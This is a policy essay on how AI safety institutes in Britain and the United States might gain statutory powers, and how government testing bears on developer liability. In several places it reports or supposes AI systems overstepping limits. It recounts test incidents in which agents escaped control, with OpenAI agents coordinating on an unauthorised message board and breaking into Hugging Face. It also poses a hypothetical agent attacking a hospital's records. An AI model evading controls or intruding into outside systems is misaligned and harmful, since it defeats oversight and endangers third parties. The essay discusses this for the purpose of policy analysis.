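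The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, favours giving the safety institute statutory powers and having it work closely with sector regulators. The argument for linking them is that much of the harm depends on where people use a model. The same wrong answer may be harmless in a video game and fatal in a hospital, and a medical regulator will understand the hospital better than AI testers will. But the Tony Blair Institute's paper pointed out that many sector regulators lack the money, staff or powers to deal with AI, and some uses, such as educational software, have no dedicated regulator. No sector regulator has an obvious duty to examine a general-purpose model before its release, either. If a model could help people make biological weapons, waiting until someone used it in a regulated industry would be too late.

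*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, "principles-based" regulator for the most advanced AI development. Such a regulator sets the result that companies must achieve, such as keeping the risk of a catastrophe very low, and lets them work out how. This principle would outlast a detailed rule about a particular test, which could be obsolete within a year. However, a company may not know whether it has complied until the regulator tells it. The regulator would also need staff with enough expertise to challenge a developer's explanation, and would probably try to hire them from the institute.

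These positions are closer than they look, because Parliament could give the five powers to different bodies. Air accident investigators in Britain and the United States, for example, can demand evidence from an airline or manufacturer, but they do not license aircraft or fine anyone. They publish findings and recommendations, and the aviation regulator decides what to do. An AI institute with similar authority could insist on testing a model and leave decisions about its release to another body. This would deal with ControlAI's complaint about voluntary access, but not its wish for licences. It would also preserve some of the trust that the Tony Blair Institute's paper valued, since the testers could not impose penalties themselves, although developers would still know that a bad result might lead to one.

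### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

Nuclear power is the best-known case of a government giving one body conflicting jobs. In 1954 the US Congress allowed private companies to own reactors. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, a federal agency, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from its hazards.

By the early 1970s many people doubted that the commission could do both. In 1972 and 1973 it held long public hearings on the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor after a pipe burst. Some specialists from the commission or its laboratories testified that they had less confidence in these systems than its official position implied. Critics argued that an agency committed to building reactors had reason to play down such doubts.

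In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and a separate agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

This history is a good argument for separating the regulation of AI from its promotion, but it does not show that regulation should also be separated from testing. When Congress separated promotion from regulation, it gave the new regulator its own research office so that its staff would not have to rely on the industry or on the agency developing reactors.

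The US centre would therefore be a poor choice of regulator while it keeps its present duties. It evaluates models for danger but is also supposed to help American companies and resist burdensome foreign rules. That is uncomfortably close to the job Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954, which was to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The UK institute has a narrower role, and its conflict of interest comes mainly from its move to the Cabinet Office, which is also responsible for spreading AI through the public sector. Statutory independence would reduce that conflict more than taking testing away from a future regulator would.

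Separating regulation from promotion did not solve everything in the nuclear industry either. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, many of whose staff had come from the old one. Later critics complained that the regulator had become too cautious because it would be blamed for an accident but get no credit for cheap, clean electricity. In 2024 Congress told it to update its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator could also turn out too promotional or too cautious.

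The comparison is poor in other ways. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for reactor designs and owned laboratories that developed them, so its reputation depended on the technology's success. AI institutes do not build the frontier models they test. A reactor also stays in one place, where an inspector can visit it and order the operator to shut it down. A British regulator could block sales of an American model in Britain, but the developer could keep running it in California.

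The most important difference may be where the experts work. In 1974 the government and its laboratories employed a large share of the country's nuclear specialists, so Congress could divide them between two agencies and leave both with enough. Most specialists in frontier AI work for the companies that develop it. The UK institute has little more than 100 technical staff, and if a new regulator recruited half of them, both bodies might be unable to test the next model properly. A separate regulator would need a legal right to the institute's help, or enough money to train its own staff.

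## What changes when a statute is passed

The British and American governments set up their institutes by executive decision, and either could close its institute the same way. Politicians in both countries want to establish the institutes by statute. That would make them harder to close, but might change nothing for the companies whose models they test. Legislators can found an institute by giving duties only to officials, such as hiring testers and reporting every year. To bind developers, they must also impose duties on companies and set penalties for ignoring them.

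Either sort of law can exist without the other. California's 2025 act on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but legislators did not create an institute to test the models. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, the AI minister recalled a much older example (Narayan, 2026). Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

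Narayan's lesson was that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. The history also supports the view that expert institutions need laws to enforce. The 1833 act that created four factory inspectors also limited children's working hours, so an inspector could take action against an owner who worked a ten-year-old for twelve hours. Britain's AI institute has far more than four experts, but it has no equivalent act to enforce.

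### Founding the US centre in law

In June 2026 the science committee of the House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill to give the US centre a statutory footing. Under the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, which would be the centre's fourth name. The director's main duties would be to:

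- evaluate frontier systems from the United States and from adversaries such as China
- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, covering classified and unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- improve defences against jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and publish them after consulting developers
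- compare American progress in AI with that of rival countries

All of these are instructions to officials, so a developer could still ignore the standards or refuse to sign an agreement. The director would have a legal duty to evaluate American frontier systems but no right to obtain one before its release. If a company refused access, the testers would have to wait for the public version. A separate clause rules out "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" for the director.

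The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only sets out what legislators think a programme should receive. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations acts, normally every year, so the centre could be established in statute and still get $10 million, as it did in 2026, or nothing.

$20 million would pay for about 57 people, roughly twice the centre's present staff, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of staff costs. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew it because he could not yet say how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 on specially recruited technical experts, who could be paid as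 much as the Vice President. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

After the committee's vote, the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. In late November NIST was using a name for the centre that does not appear in the bill, which suggests that Congress had not passed the bill. Even if Congress passed it, the centre's legal basis would expire after five years unless legislators renewed it.

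In the Senate, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell reintroduced a similar bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. The bill would authorise the centre to work with industry on standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines, all voluntary, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*. It would also create places to test new technology at the national laboratories, offer prizes for solving research problems and open more federal data to researchers.

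Its history shows how hard it is to pass even a law that imposes no requirements on companies. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the first version in 2024, with broad support from industry. The sponsors hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but a few Republican senators resisted and it was left out. One of them, Ted Cruz, now chairs the Commerce Committee.

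### What a legal foundation would protect

The US centre's dispute over publication in June 2026 is a good test of what a founding act could do. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out Trump's executive order of 2 June. The centre would keep testing models and sharing its findings inside government. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

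If the House bill had been law that week, the commerce secretary could not have closed the centre or dropped its duty to evaluate models. The White House would have had to include the director in any joint policy process on AI, and the director could have sent assessments directly to the National Security Council. An annual report to Congress would have had to cover new AI capabilities that might affect national security. The centre would have been better able to argue its case, and some of its findings would have reached legislators, though these clauses would not have prevented the dispute.

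The public reports would probably have stopped anyway. A clause headed "Optional publication" allows the director to publish an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate. The director could lawfully publish despite an instruction not to, but the commerce secretary appoints the director, and the bill doesn't protect him or her from dismissal. The White House has already removed one head of the centre after four days.

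A duty to publish within, say, 60 days would be stronger, because testers would no longer depend on the goodwill of whoever was in office. Officials who wanted to withhold results would have to tell the director to break the law, and Congress could ask them why. The drafters would need exceptions for classified material and for details that could help an attacker, and some developers might be less willing to hand over models if they knew that criticism was certain to follow.

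The House bill would protect companies' secrets more firmly than it would protect the centre's freedom to publish. Officials would need a developer's consent to release information it had provided, even under a freedom of information request. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned.

This clause might encourage developers to be open, as confidential reporting does in aviation, but it could also make the centre's work less useful to regulators. When the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreigners, a senior official testified that the centre had done the technical analysis. Under the bill, Anthropic could have argued that the order rested on information it had supplied for testing. It is unclear whether a test result counts as information from the company that lent the model.

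Political support can also sustain an institute that has no statute. Britain's has survived two changes of prime minister, one of which brought a new party to power, and a move to another department. A small American centre backed by an act but without White House support might be worse off.

### Duties on American developers

Obernolte also has a more ambitious plan. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would establish the US centre in law and place duties on developers. Lori Trahan is a Democrat, so the plan has support from both parties. The text, dated 2 June, is a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment.

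The draft defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Its duties would apply to developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $50 million the year before, and the heaviest duties to those whose revenue exceeded $500 million. A company with $2 billion in revenue that is about to release a new frontier model would therefore face the heaviest duties.

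1. Within a year of the act's passage, the company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This explains how it sets its risk thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside assessors, guards the model's weights and manages dangers from using the model internally.
2. By the day of release, it must publish a report with the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property.
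3. If thieves copy the weights, the safeguards fail or the company loses control of the model, it must report this to the US centre within 15 days of finding out. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours.
4. Licensed private auditors check whether the company has complied, and whether its precautions are good enough.

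A company that broke the disclosure and reporting rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day of each violation. A violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A developer just above the $50 million threshold could owe a year's revenue after about 50 days, though a court need not impose the maximum.

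#### The centre as supervisor of the auditors

The US centre would license the auditors, write their rules on conflicts of interest, review their findings and suspend those who did poor work. It would have $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and large developers. It would therefore regulate auditing firms but still not the companies they audit. It could refer a developer to the attorney general, who could sue. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the incident reports could also sue. The draft's ban on using companies' information to regulate them is hard to reconcile with this arrangement, and the draft would need to specify how the two work together.

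None of the centre's 27 listed duties would allow it to block a model. The attorney general could ask a court to order a developer to comply with the disclosure rules, so a judge might delay a launch until the developer published its report. That power is much narrower than the European Commission's right to have a model withdrawn because of the danger it poses.

Obernolte and Trahan try to define how much risk is acceptable. Under their definition, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $3 trillion in damage, and its benefits are worth $10 billion. The expected damage is $3 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes, though many people would refuse that gamble. The definition doesn't specify how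 much extra caution a rare disaster deserves, so the centre, a technical body, might end up making that political choice when it wrote the auditors' standards.

A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wanted legislators to go further. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding safety standards set by the government instead of by AI companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The House draft would require such audits, but it would let developers set their own risk thresholds in the frameworks they publish. Roll Call reported that it would also displace many state AI laws.

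#### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so the US centre would not have the licensing role that Obernolte and Trahan propose for it. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

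A hearing before a judge would have been valuable in June, when the Commerce Department used doubtful legal authority to stop Anthropic's models. But it is hard to prove that an attack is imminent, even when testers can show that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The government would need to know who was planning the attack, and by then the model might already be on sale.

The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training before there was a finished model to release or steal. Amodei also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes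 a general pause.

Someone in government would have to judge which training was too risky. The US centre is the obvious candidate, but its staff of about 30 could hardly both monitor several laboratories and test every new model. David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had criticised Anthropic in June, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. The accusation is plausible in general, since large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones. It is less convincing here because a power to block training would mostly affect the companies with the largest models, including Anthropic.

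### The British promise

The British government accepted the case for both sorts of law in January 2025. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, records that ministers agreed AI needed its own legislation and said they would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. They also promised to put the UK institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its *voluntary* work with developers.

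Neither promise has become law. By June 2026 some members of the House of Lords had lost patience. On 4 June one speaker complained that waiting had led to "partial, piecemeal and voluntary action", in a debate republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2026). Job seekers, for instance, might miss out on a shortlist without knowing that an AI system had rejected them, and would have little redress if they found out.

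#### The response to the summer's incidents

The pressure grew after AI agents escaped their operators' control in several tests that summer. In July some of OpenAI's agents got round the limits of a test by coordinating on an unauthorised message board, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September (House of Commons, 2026) what reporting rules covered such incidents and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

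Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* what the government was doing about the incidents. He announced no law on frontier AI. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build a team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. A cybersecurity bill would require organisations that run critical services, such as hospitals and power companies, to manage threats that include AI. Those duties would apply to possible victims of an attack, not to the developers of the models.

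Narayan argued that existing good practice, together with thorough monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But those who failed to follow good practice included staff at two of the world's leading AI companies and at the government's own institute. When experts that capable neglect a voluntary precaution, there is a fairly strong case for making it compulsory. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations the agents attacked had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards, so improving victims' defences may not be enough.

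Other parliamentarians, on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, were worried about more ordinary harms, such as the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. A statute on frontier models might do little about these. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, described the law as "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some part of AI, but no single body coordinates them.

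The minister's language varied over the next few weeks. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Around the end of the month he told an audience at the Labour Party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan claimed that Britain's copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but does not need the state's permission. Copyright law also would not stop a developer that paid for all its data from building a dangerous model.

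In the speech of 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He did not say where that was.

### The ten gaps

Byrne's committee gave its own answer on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) was the work of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members. They praised the UK institute but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They identified ten gaps:

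1. no definition of acceptable harms and no risk thresholds
2. no legal power to obtain access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release
5. no requirement for evidence of safety before release
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents
7. no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
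8. too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models
9. inadequate rules on liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The committee recommended action on all of them. Its members did not think a single act would be enough, so they suggested combining targeted laws on known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention.

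The gaps that affect the institute's work most directly are access, incident reporting and the power to stop a release, and filling each would address a different failure. A right of access would help when a developer keeps a new model from the testers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. It would not have helped anyone in Britain learn about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because that happened in OpenAI's own test. To learn of such incidents, ministers would need a reporting rule like the 15-day deadline in the American draft. Even with access and incident reports, testers may disagree with the company about the danger. Somebody must then be able to overrule the company because, as the committee pointed out, voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

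Parliament does not have to give all three powers to the UK institute. The committee wanted a government accountable to Parliament to decide, on expert advice, which risks to accept, so a minister might decide whether to order a halt, subject to a right of appeal.

The committee acknowledged that most leading models come from American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's legal reach. A British halt could do little beyond ending sales in Britain, so the committee's members also began collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention.

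#### The Prime Minister's answer

Governments normally have two months to respond to a committee's report, which gives ministers until mid-January. The closest thing to a reply so far came on 30 November, when Byrne questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, at a hearing. Byrne published a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham read from a letter the UK institute had sent him the day before. The institute's scientists believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

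Burnham then proposed four principles:

- people should control AI at every level, and be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents rapidly
- independent experts, possibly based inside the laboratories, should check how developers manage risk
- governments should try to get the most good from AI while limiting the danger

Byrne noted that the principles echoed his committee's report. Rapid reporting and independent checks correspond to two of the gaps it identified, and the ability to intervene comes close to a power to stop. But Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation before the G20 presidency. Khan (2026) wrote the next day, in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, that principles are not laws and that the government had still not committed to new laws.

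### Whether a statute would age too quickly

The Lords speaker in June identified two common objections to legislation, that it is too soon to legislate and that rules will stifle innovation. Both have some merit, but much depends on how legislators write the law.

Few small firms train frontier models, because 10^26 operations cost at least tens of millions of dollars. The American draft would place no frontier-developer duties on a start-up that builds a legal assistant on someone else's model, and its revenue thresholds exempt many other firms. Objections about innovation often focus on small firms, but they are stronger for medium-sized developers trying to catch up with the leaders. If an audit and the paperwork cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion.

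The thresholds also leave a gap. A new laboratory could raise $3 billion from investors, train a very dangerous model and owe no duties under the draft because it had sold almost nothing the year before. Legislators could close this gap by counting spending on computing as well as revenue, without affecting the start-up with the legal assistant.

The worry about timing is more serious. At a doubling every five months, the length of cyber task that frontier models could complete grew about twentyfold in the 22 months between the government's promise of a consultation and the committee's report. An act passed in January 2025 with a detailed list of tests would be nearly useless by now. But Britain also went those 22 months without an act while the models became more powerful.

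The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American draft could become just as outdated. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a model that needs 4 × 10^26 operations today would need only 5 × 10^25 in three years. It would then fall below the threshold without being any safer, and Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

Legislators can avoid much of this by delegating the technical detail. Under the House committee's bill, the centre would define a frontier system by what it can do and update the definition when necessary. The European Commission can similarly update the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a much older example. It requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and ministers and the safety regulator fill in the details through regulations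 and codes of practice. The act is still in force, although most of the machinery in use when Parliament passed it has since been replaced.

Other parts of a statute need not change with each new model. Parliament could decide now who may demand a model for testing, how soon a company must report an accident, who may halt a release and where the company can appeal. These rules would have made as much sense in 2023 as they do today.

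Delegation also has drawbacks. A minister who can tighten a rule without a vote can usually loosen it too, and an agency may take years to write one. American agencies lost some freedom in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to say explicitly what the centre may decide. A general duty of the British sort is harder to apply to a frontier model, where companies and testers still disagree about which precautions work, than to a factory, where inspectors have two centuries of experience.

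## How government testing bears on liability

If a company broke the reporting rules in the American draft, it would pay a penalty to the government. Anyone it had hurt would get none of that money and would have to sue for compensation. Their chances would depend on liability law, which judges have mostly developed case by case and legislatures can change.

Suppose an AI agent working for a customer of its developer breaks into a hospital's computers and corrupts the prescription records. A patient receives ten times the right dose and suffers brain damage. The hospital spends £2 million on rebuilding its systems. Neither the patient nor the hospital has ever dealt with the developer, so they have no contract to rely on.

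### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under **negligence**, the patient has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Causation can be the hardest to prove. If the developer cut its testing short by a week, she must show that another week would probably have revealed the fault. Courts are reluctant to award the hospital damages in negligence because its loss is purely financial. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law article by Ramakrishnan, proposes an exception for cases where a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

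Under **strict liability**, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a template bill for American states that would extend the rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless or that the model was defective. According to the institute's summary, victims could bring class actions, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to other companies.

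Under **product liability**, a producer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. The victim of a manufacturing defect need not prove carelessness, but for a design defect, many American courts ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to the test for negligence. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead. Ramakrishnan also points out that product liability does not cover a model that escapes while its developer is using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have to sue for negligence.

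Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule suits frontier AI. Gabriel Weil favours strict liability because some harmful behaviour may be impossible to predict or prevent with current science. Weil argues that a court then cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such an unpredictable model can itself be negligent. Similarly, a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take, even if it makes the pills carefully.

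Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence is that developers capture only part of the benefit of their models. A model that finds software flaws may protect millions of people who never pay for it. If the developer had to compensate everyone harmed by criminals using the model, it might withhold the model even though the public would be better off with it. This is a good reason for caution about strict liability for misuse. The argument is weaker in the hospital's case, because few people benefit from an agent that breaks into computers without instructions.

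### What a test changes in the calculation

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from an American case of 1947, about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

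*B* < *P* × *L*.

If a safeguard costs £5 million and would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a £10 billion loss, the expected loss without it is £10 million, so a careful developer would pay for it. If further testing lowers the estimated chance to 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to £1 million, and the developer may reasonably do without the safeguard.

| Estimated chance | Expected loss | Who bears the £10 billion under negligence | Who bears it under strict liability |
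|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £10 million | The developer, if it left out the safeguard | The developer |
| 1 in 10,000 | £1 million | The victims | The developer |

A developer that considers only money and can afford to pay damages would make the same decision about the safeguard under either rule. It would spend £5 million to avoid an expected bill of £10 million, but not to avoid one of £1 million. The rules differ over who pays if the unlikely accident happens anyway. Better testing can improve the estimate in the first column, but judges or legislators have to choose between the rules in the last two.

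Real cases are rarely this clear. With these figures, the safeguard is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 1 in 2,000. An institute can't measure that chance directly, because its tests show what a model can do, and someone else has to estimate how people will use it. Experts for the two sides could start from the same test result and disagree about whether the chance is above or below that threshold.

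English judges usually weigh the same factors without doing the calculation. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball had hit a woman in the road outside a ground. Balls had reached the road only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords decided that the club had not been negligent. Judges also consider what a careful person would have known at the time. If a developer recklessly releases a model in 2026, a reassuring test in 2027 cannot excuse the release, but an alarming result could oblige the developer to warn its customers or withdraw the model.

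### How a test result can enter a claim

#### As proof that the developer knew

Suppose the UK institute had told the developer, a month before release, that its agent sometimes attacked outside computers when it got stuck. If the developer released the agent without fixing the problem, the patient's lawyers could use the institute's message to show that the developer knew of the danger. In the United States, such evidence can also persuade a jury to award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation.

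A company has a reason not to look for problems, because a study that finds a risk may later help someone sue. Ramakrishnan explains that makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive. It is a bigger problem for an institute whose testing is voluntary, because a cautious company lawyer can advise against taking part.

Liability could also affect how a company releases a model. The developer's logs may record an attack that uses a model on its own servers, but if the attacker downloaded an open-weight model, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. A developer worried about lawsuits might therefore prefer to release the weights, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem would be worse under strict liability, because under negligence the developer would at least have to consider that a court might find the choice careless.

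Legislators could impose extra damages on a developer that causes harm after failing to employ independent evaluators, as Ramakrishnan suggests. A lawyer considering whether to advise against testing would then have to weigh the risk of those damages against the risk that testing would produce evidence of harm. Yet Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would fully remove the incentive to avoid finding or disclosing that evidence.

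#### As proof of reasonable care

A developer can also use test results in its own defence. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI after the teenager's suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged it and that the company had cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI said that it had thoroughly tested the model, GPT-4o, for risks to users' mental health and that "GPT-4o passed that testing".

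A pass is relevant evidence, but a court would want to know what the test covered. OpenAI had acknowledged that August that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a good score on short ones would not rebut the family's claim. American courts generally treat official safety standards as a minimum, and a jury can decide that a careful company would have done more. Following industry practice is not a complete defence either. In 1932 Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have let their crews hear the weather forecast. Few tugs had radios then, but Hand thought a whole industry could be careless in not adopting them.

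*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, and argues that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible for a company that acts on what it finds, but if a company finds a serious danger and releases the model anyway, the same documents would help the people suing it.

The patient may have trouble finding an expert to interpret any of this. According to Ramakrishnan, many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and need their cooperation to keep testing. Government scientists could be better witnesses, although the UK institute also depends on companies' goodwill. Ramakrishnan proposes a rule that would reduce the need for experts. Under it, a jury could infer without further evidence that the developer had been careless if a model did something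 that would be a serious crime for a person, such as breaking into a hospital's computers.

#### As the condition of a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would tie a safe harbour directly to government testing. The bill covers "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to property rights. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

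A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents, one describing how it tests for and manages the risk of such harm and one summarising the results for the model in question. A developer with a similar safety protocol could instead qualify for this protection by signing an agreement with a federal agency. The agreement would have to give the agency access to the developer's models for evaluation and allow the government to release information about evaluations of publicly available models. The US centre's voluntary agreements might well meet these conditions.

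The bill would not require a model to pass any test. A developer could sign the agreement, receive a worrying result and still claim protection, unless a court found that releasing the model was reckless. The publication clause would allow, but not require, officials to publish their findings, so developers could keep the safe harbour even under an order like the one that silenced the US centre in June. The size threshold is also odd, because a careless developer could owe compensation if its model killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

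In May, Illinois legislators passed a different measure, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It requires large AI companies to adopt plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

### How other laws treat official tests

American law has given government approvals and investigations very different effects on private claims.

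| Official work | What the statute says | Effect on claims for damages |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval of a high-risk medical device | States may not impose different or additional requirements | Bars most claims that the approved design or label was unsafe |
| Approval of a prescription drug and its label | No equivalent clause | Victims can still claim that the warning was inadequate |
| Accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board | Nobody may use any part of it in a civil action for damages | Victims can sue, but need other evidence |

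The first row is the result of *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2008. Charles Riegel sued the manufacturer of a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through its most rigorous process, in which it spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each device. A 1976 act of Congress barred states from setting requirements for devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The justices held, by eight votes to one, that "requirements" included the duties a state court enforces in a lawsuit, so the claim failed. Victims can still sue if a manufacturer departs from what the FDA approved.

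A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a similar claim succeed. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of the danger, but a Vermont jury thought the warning was too weak. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had not enacted a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the label without waiting for permission. The FDA had declared in 2006 that its approval of a label displaced such claims, but the court gave that opinion little weight.

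The same agency had approved both products after a careful review. The two cases differed largely because of the wording Congress had chosen. Judges still have to interpret that wording, and Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Riegel*, doubted that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' right to sue.

The depth of the review can also matter. In 1996 the court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that reached the market by a quicker route, in which officials spent about 20 hours checking that a device was equivalent to an older one and did not really decide whether it was safe. The US centre's evaluations are more thorough, but its staff do not decide whether a model is safe either. A developer could not use *Riegel* to argue that a voluntary test protected it from lawsuits, because no act of Congress gives the test that effect.

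The rule on accident reports has a different purpose, which is to encourage pilots and manufacturers to talk frankly and to keep investigators from spending their time helping one side win a lawsuit. The board's regulations let victims use investigators' factual reports, and let investigators testify about what they saw, but keep the board's conclusions about the cause out of court. Legislators could adopt the same rule for AI institutes. A hospital's lawyers could then use the record of what an agent did in a test, but not the institute's opinion that the developer should have delayed its release. That would remove only some of a developer's reasons to avoid testing, because the facts alone may be damaging.

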